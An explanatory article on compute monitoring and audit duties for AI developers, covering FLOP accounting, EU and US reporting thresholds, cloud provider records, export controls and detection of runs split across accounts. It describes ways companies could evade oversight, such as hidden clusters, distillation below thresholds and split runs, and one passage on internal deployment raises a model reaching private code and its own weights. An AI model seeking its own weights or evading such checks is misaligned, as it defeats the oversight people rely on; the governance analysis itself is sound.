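# Compute monitoring and audit duties for AI developers

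## What outsiders can and cannot see of AI training

Compute monitoring and audit duties are two ways of finding out how companies build and run powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Compute is the computing power that trains or runs AI models, and the specialised chips that supply it. Compute monitoring means collecting evidence of how much compute a company uses and for what kind of work. An audit duty requires a company to keep records and let an independent auditor check its claims against them. Both address the fact that outsiders cannot enter the data centres and internal networks where the work happens, and that most of what the public knows about it comes from the companies themselves.

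### Training, inference and the loop that joins them

A modern AI model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. A training run is the computation that sets or changes those weights. In the simplest case, the developer's software feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. A run's size is usually measured by its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it performs. A cruder measure is the GPU-hour, one AI chip in use for one hour.

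Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answers. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular product gives an enormous number of answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most AI compute already went to inference. The balance differs at the companies that build the most capable models. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D in 2025, and that R&D took the larger share in 2024.

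Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model attempts a task, such as a maths problem, many times. A checking program or a second model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to favour those that scored well. The updated model then generates the next batch. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that generating these attempts runs on the same inference engines that companies use to serve customers. Generation took 49% of an average training step in their tests, 58% when the model wrote out longer reasoning, and from roughly 70% to over 90% in earlier measurements they collected. In the training jobs behind *History Rhymes* (2025), it took 91% of the time for a maths model and 84% for a coding model, and more than 95% once the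 researchers allowed longer answers.

These are shares of time, not FLOP, and they vary with the length of the answers, so no single figure holds for reinforcement learning in general. They still complicate monitoring from outside, because the chips spend much of such a training run doing inference, with the outputs used to update the weights instead of being sent to a customer. Some differences from ordinary inference remain. When the weight update waits for every attempt to finish, a few long attempts can leave other chips idle, and after each update the new weights have to be sent to the chips that generate answers. Whether an observer can reliably detect these differences is an empirical question.

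### Who holds the evidence

The developer holds nearly all the evidence about how a model was trained, including the code, data, logs, saved weights and records of failed runs. It also has the strongest interest in what that evidence shows, so the evidence others hold matters.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI, and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. These providers know how many chips each customer has and for how long, but not necessarily what the customer computes on them. Outsiders can learn less this way about Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, because the parent company owns the chips and there is no separate provider to ask.

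Chip makers know who buys their chips. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, and Epoch AI uses this figure to estimate who owns the chips. But sales records only identify the owner, who is often not the user. Google falls partly outside this check because about three quarters of its compute comes from chips it designs itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Google can be the designer, owner and user of those chips.

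The power supplier can also confirm how much electricity a data center uses, but not whether it went into training a new model or answering users' questions. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a connection of that size requires permits and a negotiated allocation. Power capacity can also be roughly converted into a number of chips. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its electrical capacity over time, which was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. From the last figure, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million "H100-equivalents", a unit that expresses different chips as a number of H100s, with a range from 1.25 to 2.2 million.

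### What a released model leaves hidden

Anyone can test a released model by scoring its answers to questions, and if the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can run it. Outsiders can learn a good deal this way about what the model can do, but little about how the developer trained it.

Company disclosures fill only part of the gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they make public. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data and training compute were among the topics on which companies revealed least. The two averages are not fully comparable because the 2025 index changed many criteria and added new companies. But some of the decline clearly reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, reported its training compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP) and energy use in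 2024 but neither in 2025.

A published figure for training compute would in any case usually cover the final run alone, the one that produced the model with a name. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the estimated cost of such runs with everything that three companies spent on compute for research and development:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
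|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Three AI companies spent most of their research compute budgets on experiments at various scales, on generating synthetic training data and on models they never released. The figures for the two Chinese companies exist only because both had to disclose their spending when they went public. The sample is small and the margins of error are wide. The shares also measure money, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the cost, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Someone who knew the exact size of every named model would still miss most of this spending.

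Internal deployment, a company's own use of a model, including before any public release, is even harder to observe. Sastry and colleagues argue that some risks may be more severe there, since a model inside the company may find it easier to reach private code and even its own weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, points out that tests of public products cannot reveal such use. It adds that a dishonest company might recognise the tester and fake the answers, although this may be difficult, and that a model's behaviour alone does not establish how it was trained. A model that helps with an attack may have had weak safeguards from the start, or somebody may have removed good ones through further training.

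### Why compute is a useful place to look

Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace. Chips are neither, and this contrast is the core of the argument that Sastry and colleagues made in 2024. The idea was not new: they credit T. Hwang, writing in 2018, as among the first to point out the importance of compute for governing AI, and their own paper works the case out in more detail. They name four properties:

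- *Detectability.* Large-scale training needs thousands of chips, a building to house them, cooling and a great deal of power.
- *Excludability.* Whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, and two users cannot have the same computing power at the same moment.
- *Quantifiability.* One can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. Nothing comparable exists for the talent of a research team.
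- *Concentration.* Very few companies make and own the hardware.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief that gives the view of the Board's scientists and not that of the United Nations, repeats these four and adds a fifth, listed first, that frontier models cannot do without compute. It also argues that methods for reading a model's inner workings are still too weak to prove anything to another party, so a verifier has to start from something else. The Board thinks the amount and allocation of compute are among the things outsiders could check now or soon. The brief lists four routes: audits by people, software that keeps hard-to-falsify records, hardware mechanisms, and protection for whistleblowers.

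Both the manufacture and the ownership of AI chips are concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the Board. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could trace at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Researchers can calculate such percentages from company accounts and analysts' estimates, which is some evidence that compute can be counted. Epoch AI used the same means to estimate a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

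Epoch AI's median estimates of the computing power used by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly two fifths of that world total at most. These estimates are uncertain. The range for DeepMind is 1 to 2.5 million, because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products.

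A bigger obstacle is that hardware is general-purpose. Outsiders who find a data centre still cannot tell which models it trains, as Sastry and colleagues concede, and most data centres run other work as well. Detection also gets harder as laboratories acquire more hardware. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A run that would have stood out a few years ago can now take up only a small share of a laboratory's hardware. Training spread over many sites would be harder still to detect.

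Monitoring aimed at industrial clusters will also miss some specialised models that need little compute but could still do harm. Sastry and colleagues accept this gap and recommend excluding small-scale computing altogether, partly to protect privacy. Individuals and university groups would therefore be monitored mainly when they rent chips on an industrial scale. One way to draw that line is with training compute thresholds, which are amounts of FLOP above which extra legal duties apply.

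### Monitoring, evaluation and audit

Suppose a company claims that before releasing a model, it tested how well the model could assist cyberattacks and found the risk acceptable. In an evaluation, testers run such tests and report how the model behaves. Compute monitoring could provide evidence about whether the company kept using its chips for training after the tests. An audit is an independent check of a company's claims or practices against evidence that is not public. Here, the auditor would want to know which version the company tested, who saw the results, and whether anyone left out the bad ones.

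In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that an evaluation of one model, however rigorous, cannot settle whether a company is safe, because risk also arises from its hardware, security and decision-making. They want auditors to examine internal deployment and the allocation of compute as well as the products on sale. At present, most outside assessments rely on public information, and when a developer does grant access, it can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor may publish. Models and the software around them also change so often that a correct audit finding may mislead within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want periodic audits alongside continuous automated monitoring. They also propose a scale of assurance levels to express how much confidence an audit can give.

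All of this depends on auditability, which means that records, systems and access are arranged so that an outsider can check a claim. Even an honest company can lack it. If nobody kept the logs that tie a test result to a particular version of the weights, nobody can confirm the claim about cyberattacks, even if it is true.

### Declared and undeclared use

Computer scientists call the party that makes a claim about its computation the prover and the party that checks the claim the verifier. Baker and colleagues borrow these terms and divide the verifier's task into checking whether the prover's declared uses of compute are accurate and checking for undeclared uses. They devised this division for agreements between states, but the prover can also be a company.

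Take an invented company, Fennimore AI. It declares one large training run, on 10,000 H100 chips for 90 days. That makes 21.6 million GPU-hours. The conversion to FLOP is a multiplication:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. The peak is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 35% utilisation the run comes to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 15% it comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵. Denain and Wu use roughly this range for ordinary training on similar chips. A verifier who has counted the chips and days correctly therefore still has an estimate that is uncertain by more than a factor of two, and needs Fennimore's own records to narrow it.

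Those records can also help a verifier check the rest of the declaration. Fennimore might have trained on different data from what it listed, or released a different version of the model from the one the run produced. Baker and colleagues add that an accurate declaration can describe something that breaks a rule, so the verifier has to check whether what was declared follows the rules as well as whether the declaration is true.

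Suppose Fennimore also rents 4,000 chips in another city, through a subsidiary, and uses them for reinforcement learning on a model it has not announced. Over the same 90 days they provide 8.6 million GPU-hours, two fifths of the declared amount. The records of the declared run need not mention these chips, so a verifier could repeat every step of that run, find it correct and still not learn that the second cluster exists. Evidence of it would have to come from the landlord, the chip seller or the power company. Fennimore could also use the declared cluster itself for something else, in spare capacity or after day 90, a possibility that Baker and colleagues treat separately.

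Whether the second cluster amounts to a breach depends on what Fennimore had to declare. If the rule covered only training runs above a certain size, the company may have fully complied, but if it covered all large uses of compute, the company concealed one. The spending figures for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai suggest that ordinary developers have a lot of compute outside their main training runs, so unexplained chips on their own are weak evidence of bad faith.

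A company that wants to hide something will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. Baker and colleagues conclude that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part, except that a company might spread a violation thinly across several parts. If a verifier would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden cluster only 20% of the time, Fennimore's chance of being caught is closer to 20%, and checking the declared run more closely will hardly raise it.

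## Counting training compute and reporting it to governments

A training compute threshold only works if developers have a common way to count FLOP and governments have some way to check the result.

### Counting from the model and from the hardware

The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, describes two methods. One starts from the design of the model:

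FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that it trains on. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trains on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The formula is meant for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the developer has to enter the number used, not the total.

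The other method is the multiplication already used for Fennimore AI: chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation. Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice, about 40% of the peak of an H100:

- 100,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second
- 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days
- 100,000 chips × 694 hours = about 69 million GPU-hours

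Counted from the model, the same total could be a dense model with one trillion parameters and about 16.7 trillion training tokens.

The hardware count depends on utilisation, which the developer has to measure or assume. For a model that took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation and calculates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At 35%, the total would be 4.6 × 10²³. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter number formats, so the developer has to use the peak speed for the format used in the run. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

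It also accepts any estimate that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%. A developer could therefore honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true total is 1.04 × 10²⁵, just above the main threshold in EU law.

### What belongs in the count

Most of the room for dispute lies in deciding which work was part of training. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that developers with a reason to look small will shift work into whatever category the rules exempt. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. DeepSeek had improved the model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and the figure left out the cost of training the "teacher" model, DeepSeek-R1. Casper and colleagues propose seven principles:

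1. Count all the compute and money that the developer spends on developing the model, including teacher models and versions it later abandons.
2. Leave out open models and datasets that the developer got free from others. The developer's own recent releases should still count, or it could publish a half-finished model and exclude the work behind it.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from the training data, so that the rules do not discourage it.
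4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are out of reach.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with a justification for each estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, either of which triggers the duties. Data written by people costs money but no compute, so a developer could otherwise trade one for the other.
7. Update the thresholds and counting rules often, for example every three or six months.

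The European Commission has a similar general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, but it exempts several things that Casper and colleagues would include.

| Compute spent on | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own fine-tuning | Counted | Counted, unless it only reduces risks |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Counted | Counted |
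| Training a teacher model for distillation | Not counted | Counted |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Not counted | Counted if part of the model's development |
| Safety tests | Not counted | Not counted if they do not also improve capabilities |
| Training an existing model whose weights the developer builds on | Counted | Not counted if others released it openly |

If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission expects it to count the compute used to generate all 100. By the same reasoning, the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning should presumably count too, although the guidelines do not mention them. The exemption for failed experiments matters more. Final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of research compute spending at each of the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, so a correct EU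 figure can leave out most of a developer's spending on research compute. The exemption is practical because one experiment may inform several later models, and there is no obvious way to divide its compute among them. Casper and colleagues accept that such grey areas will remain and rely on the itemised report to show the developer's choices.

### Ways to stay under a threshold

Even an agreed count may not reflect gains in capability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines techniques that make a model more capable with less training compute.

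Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of data. It typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, too many for any regulator to follow. But if fine-tuning is never counted, a developer could stop a large run just below the threshold and call the rest fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They derive this figure from a scaling law, an equation that relates training compute to a model's prediction error. In that equation, 14.4% more compute lowers the error by 2%, the smallest improvement they think one can distinguish from chance.

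This separates retraining from minor adjustment reasonably well, but it is a poor test of danger because a model can gain a harmful skill with little change in its average error. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a finding that one method greatly improved performance on particular tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing a model can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. That upper figure is generous, because some of their examples show only that the new model was much smaller than its teacher, not that it was as good. In one direct comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Even that saving could help a company avoid the extra duties by training a large teacher, never releasing it, and selling only a distilled model that stays below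 the threshold. The Commission's exemption for teacher models allows this. Pistillo and Villalobos would apply the extra duties to any model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models.

A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding untrained parameters, which saved 20% to 76% of the compute in the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos collected. It can also use more compute for inference, since a smaller model can match a larger one by making many attempts at a question and keeping the best. They estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can replace about 100 times more training compute. They would add that equivalent to the official count, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could be treated as a 10²⁶ FLOP model if it used 1,000 times the normal compute for each answer. However, the ratio differs between tasks and a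 developer can change the compute per answer from one day to the next, so a regulator would find this adjustment much harder to apply than the others.

### Reporting rules in the United States

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the first compute threshold in government policy. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security. Until the department set other technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour.

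The department gathered its first answers through a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024). Each company would have to say whether it had carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them a combined 5,000 hours of work a year.

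The proposal also required anyone who acquired a cluster with a peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and fast connections between its machines to report it, whatever they used it for. That threshold equals about 101,000 H100s at the peak speed used here, so a cluster of 100,000 would fall just short, although it could complete a 10²⁶ run in a month. The definition of training included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the trigger was a single run above 10²⁶. The text did not specify whether a company had to add up successive runs on the same model.

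When President Trump entered office, he revoked the executive order behind the proposed reporting rule, and his administration began a review of all actions taken under it, according to the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025). The article calls the proposed rule's fate uncertain. A separate export rule would have controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The government withdrew it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).

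California kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 53, which became law in 2025. The act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than that amount of compute, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. California uses the threshold to decide which developers have the act's other duties, such as publishing a safety framework, but unlike the federal proposal, the act does not make them report their compute each quarter. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models above the threshold only if the compute also cost more than $100 million, whereas Casper and colleagues want either measure to be enough.

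### Notification in the European Union

Under the Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech would be an exception. The act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which places it in the class of models with "systemic risk". Developers of these models have to assess and reduce those risks.

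A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that it will. Developers have to allocate chips for large runs in advance, so the Commission expects an estimate before the main run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep tracking its compute, and any further training it does on the model counts toward the same total, even after release. In the notification, the developer gives the amount to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at that figure.

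Fennimore's declared run shows that a rough count can be good enough. Its total was 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at low utilisation and 2.7 × 10²⁵ at high utilisation. Either figure would require notification in the EU, and neither would have triggered the American rule. The case is less clear for the hidden second cluster, whose 4,000 chips could have performed between 4.6 × 10²⁴ and 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Whether the EU would require notification might depend on utilisation, or on how much earlier training the unannounced model had received.

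Developers of general-purpose models must also keep up-to-date technical documentation for each model they put on the market. The act requires this documentation to include the compute used, the training time and the energy consumption, and the EU's AI Office can request it. Some open-source models are exempt, but a compute figure should still exist for many models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

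Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that a company modifying another's model takes on the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate that amount, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The one-third cutoff is more than twice the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos suggest for fine-tuning.

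These duties have applied since August 2025, though developers have extra time for models that were already on the market. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

### Who can check a reported number

A notification gives a government a compute figure and an explanation, both from the developer. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can confirm the GPU-hours used in the calculation, though not the utilisation, because providers already bill by the chip-hour, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can count the parameters, but the number of training tokens still has to come from the developer.

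An official with both kinds of evidence can compare them to catch a large understatement, but not a moderate one. Suppose the bill for the 29-day run shows 69 million GPU-hours on H100s, and the developer reports 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, calculated from parameters and tokens. These figures are consistent if the chips ran at 24% utilisation, which is ordinary. A report of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would imply 8% utilisation, low enough for the official to fairly ask what else the chips were doing. But the true total in this example was 10²⁶ FLOP, and the developer could have reported as little as 3.7 × 10²⁵ without implying a utilisation below 15%, the low end of the usual range.

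To narrow the gap, the official would need training logs or the itemised report that Casper and colleagues propose. The American rule would have relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president obtain information about industries important to national defence. As quoted in the Federal Register, the Act authorised the government to inspect records and premises and to take sworn testimony, but the rule's proposed procedure consisted of written questions and answers.

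Reported compute is harder to check when a developer owns its chips, because no outside provider bills it for their use. It is also harder to check when the developer divides work among several providers, because each sees too little to suspect a large run. Some researchers have therefore suggested also monitoring compute use below the legal threshold, so that regulators can spot split runs.

### Whether the threshold catches the right models

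The argument for compute thresholds starts from the finding that a model's prediction error falls steadily as training compute grows. Practical abilities improve less regularly. Smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Training compute can therefore show roughly how capable a model is likely to be, but not which abilities it has.

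The relationship between training compute and capability also changes over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which finds that better algorithms for language models contribute as much as doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate held after the EU adopted its act in June 2024, by September 2026 a developer could match the performance of a 10²⁵ FLOP model from June 2024 with about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a fixed threshold would miss that developer. Meanwhile, falling hardware prices bring more companies above the threshold, including some whose models are no longer close to the frontier.

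A newer model can need less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI judged in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. OpenAI had published neither figure, so this was an outside estimate. If the estimate is right, a threshold between the two totals would have covered the older, weaker model and missed the newer one. GPT-5 can also reason at length before it answers, and a count of training FLOP does not include the compute used for that reasoning.

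Some dangerous models need very little compute. MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for new drugs, normally searches for low toxicity. When researchers set it to search for high toxicity instead, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in less than six hours. The United States set a lower threshold for biological models to address this kind of risk, but a regulator may struggle to verify how much of a model's training data was biological.

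When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he questioned whether a law should select models by their cost and number of computations or by their actual risks. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* replies that compute should serve only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate compute before training, when there is still time to prepare security measures, but can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Those tests are also expensive and unstandardized, and different testers can get different results. A threshold spares small companies and academics from running them just to find out whether the law applies.

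This is a good defence of using compute to decide whom to question first. It does not justify treating every model below the threshold as safe, and there must be some way to correct the threshold's mistakes in both directions, which the EU's rules provide. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can try to show that it lacks high-impact capabilities, but bears the burden of proof. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, and can also change the threshold. California's definition of a frontier model relies on the 10²⁶ figure alone.

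## What cloud accounts, chip records and satellite images reveal

A regulator who doubts a developer's compute figure needs records that someone else keeps. Cloud providers have the most detailed ones, but for chips that developers own, the regulator has to rely on sales records, power use, satellite images and inspections.

### One customer in the provider's records

Suppose the regulator wants to know about the 4,000 H100 chips that the invented company Fennimore AI rented through a subsidiary for 90 days. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what a provider would know about such a customer. It draws on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on six interviews with commercial providers.

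When the subsidiary opens an account, the provider records its name, billing address, payment details and the internet addresses it connects from. A customer can fake much of this, and even accurate details would lead only to the subsidiary. To find Fennimore, the provider would have to look for the "beneficial owner", the person or company that ultimately controls the customer. Banks already do this for high-risk clients and sometimes commission intelligence reports on them. Heim and colleagues think cloud providers could do the same, because few customers rent chips on the scale frontier training needs.

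The bill is much harder to fake. It shows 4,000 chips for 2,160 hours each, which puts a ceiling on what the customer can have computed:

4,000 chips × 7.8 million seconds × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

No cluster runs at its peak speed for 90 days, so the true total is lower. Even if Fennimore had used a shorter number format that doubled the speed, the provider could rule out a training run above California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not one above the EU's 10²⁵. The ceiling also covers everything that ran on the chips, which might have been one large training run, twenty small ones or a chatbot service.

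The network layout helps distinguish training a model from running a chatbot. In large-scale training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so the customer needs fast connections between all of them. A chatbot can run on many small groups of chips that hardly communicate with each other. Three months of steady use also fits a training run better than a product whose traffic rises and falls with demand. Providers already record power draw and network traffic to keep their equipment working, and these records can also help classify the workload.

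The provider could conclude from this that a company of uncertain ownership had probably trained a model with at most 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reinforcement learning would make that conclusion less certain, because much of it looks like inference. The provider could not tell what data the model learned from or whether anyone tested it for safety, because providers design their services so that they normally cannot inspect a customer's code and data.

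Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to use their records much as banks do. A customer renting a very large cluster would declare what it was for, and the provider would compare the declaration with its records and ask about discrepancies. The provider would report cases that remained suspicious to the regulator, and could cut off a customer that broke the rules. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that providers now generally say they do not monitor workloads, partly to protect privacy, although they could. Heim and colleagues would give the same duties to companies that supply their own compute, but these developers would be checking themselves, so their records would be much weaker evidence.

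### Rules on identifying customers

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed a "know your customer" rule for companies that rent out servers, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* explains that American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify foreign customers' identities and report any transaction that could let a foreign person train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. These reports would not have covered Fennimore if it was American. Heim and colleagues recommend extending the checks to domestic customers who use compute at frontier scale.

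The proposal did not become binding. The AGORA database entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) lists it as not enacted, and the think tank CNAS (2026) wrote in June that cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers.

Export controls have since introduced narrower duties. These controls long restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies but not their rental. Tan gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register made exports of certain chips to China conditional on the recipient screening its remote users. A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues New Export Controls Targeting Remote Access* (2026).

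Under the November rule, exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a foreign data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has about 15,840 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. In a year of typical use, that many H100s could perform just under 10²⁵ FLOP.

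Suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers come from the restricted countries. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew of a violation. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers a permitted customer that trains models for a restricted one.

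WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has the legal authority for all of this. The bureau had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and a bill to give it the authority, the Remote Access Security Act, has not become law. Enforcement is also a problem. Tan notes that shell companies can hide who owns a customer, and that government auditors found the bureau already overstretched by its checks on physical chips.

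### Splitting a run across accounts

A developer could try to stay below a reporting threshold by dividing a training run among several accounts or providers. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could probably detect this. The name "compute structuring" comes from finance, where "structuring" means breaking up a large transaction to avoid a report to the authorities. The paper offers an argument and two algorithms but no experiment. It makes five assumptions:

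1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
2. They can record the operations, speed and network traffic of each job without reading the customer's data.
3. They know who their customers are.
4. They report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using codes in place of customers' names.
5. The developer wants its model within about 18 months, since a model that took much longer would be out of date.

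One algorithm classifies single jobs by their total operations, their operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. It labels a job as training if the job exceeds the limits on all three measures, and as possible training if it exceeds one or two. The limit on total operations has to be well below the legal threshold, or the algorithm would miss pieces of a larger run. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP where the legal threshold is 10²⁶.

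The other algorithm adds up the computation used by a customer's suspicious jobs, including jobs that run one after another and jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. For example, six jobs of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each add up to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The customer faces an inspection if the total exceeds the legal threshold or the jobs' combined speed could train a frontier model within three or four years.

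Disguising the jobs would not help much, because a developer can add fake activity but cannot remove the computation that training requires. Jobs that train one model together also have to exchange updates. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, takes up 2 terabytes, and each site would have to send updates of about that size repeatedly. Researchers have reduced this traffic about 500-fold, but only for models of up to a billion parameters on four servers with eight chips each. Seferis and Fist expect that even a 1,000-fold reduction would leave large, regular traffic at frontier scale. They concede that their method would fail if developers could train parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end.

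The assumptions about identity and reporting look weaker than the technical ones. The algorithm adds up jobs by customer, so it would miss a run split between two companies that nobody had linked. Someone would also have to collect reports from providers in several countries, which Seferis and Fist recognise as the main political obstacle.

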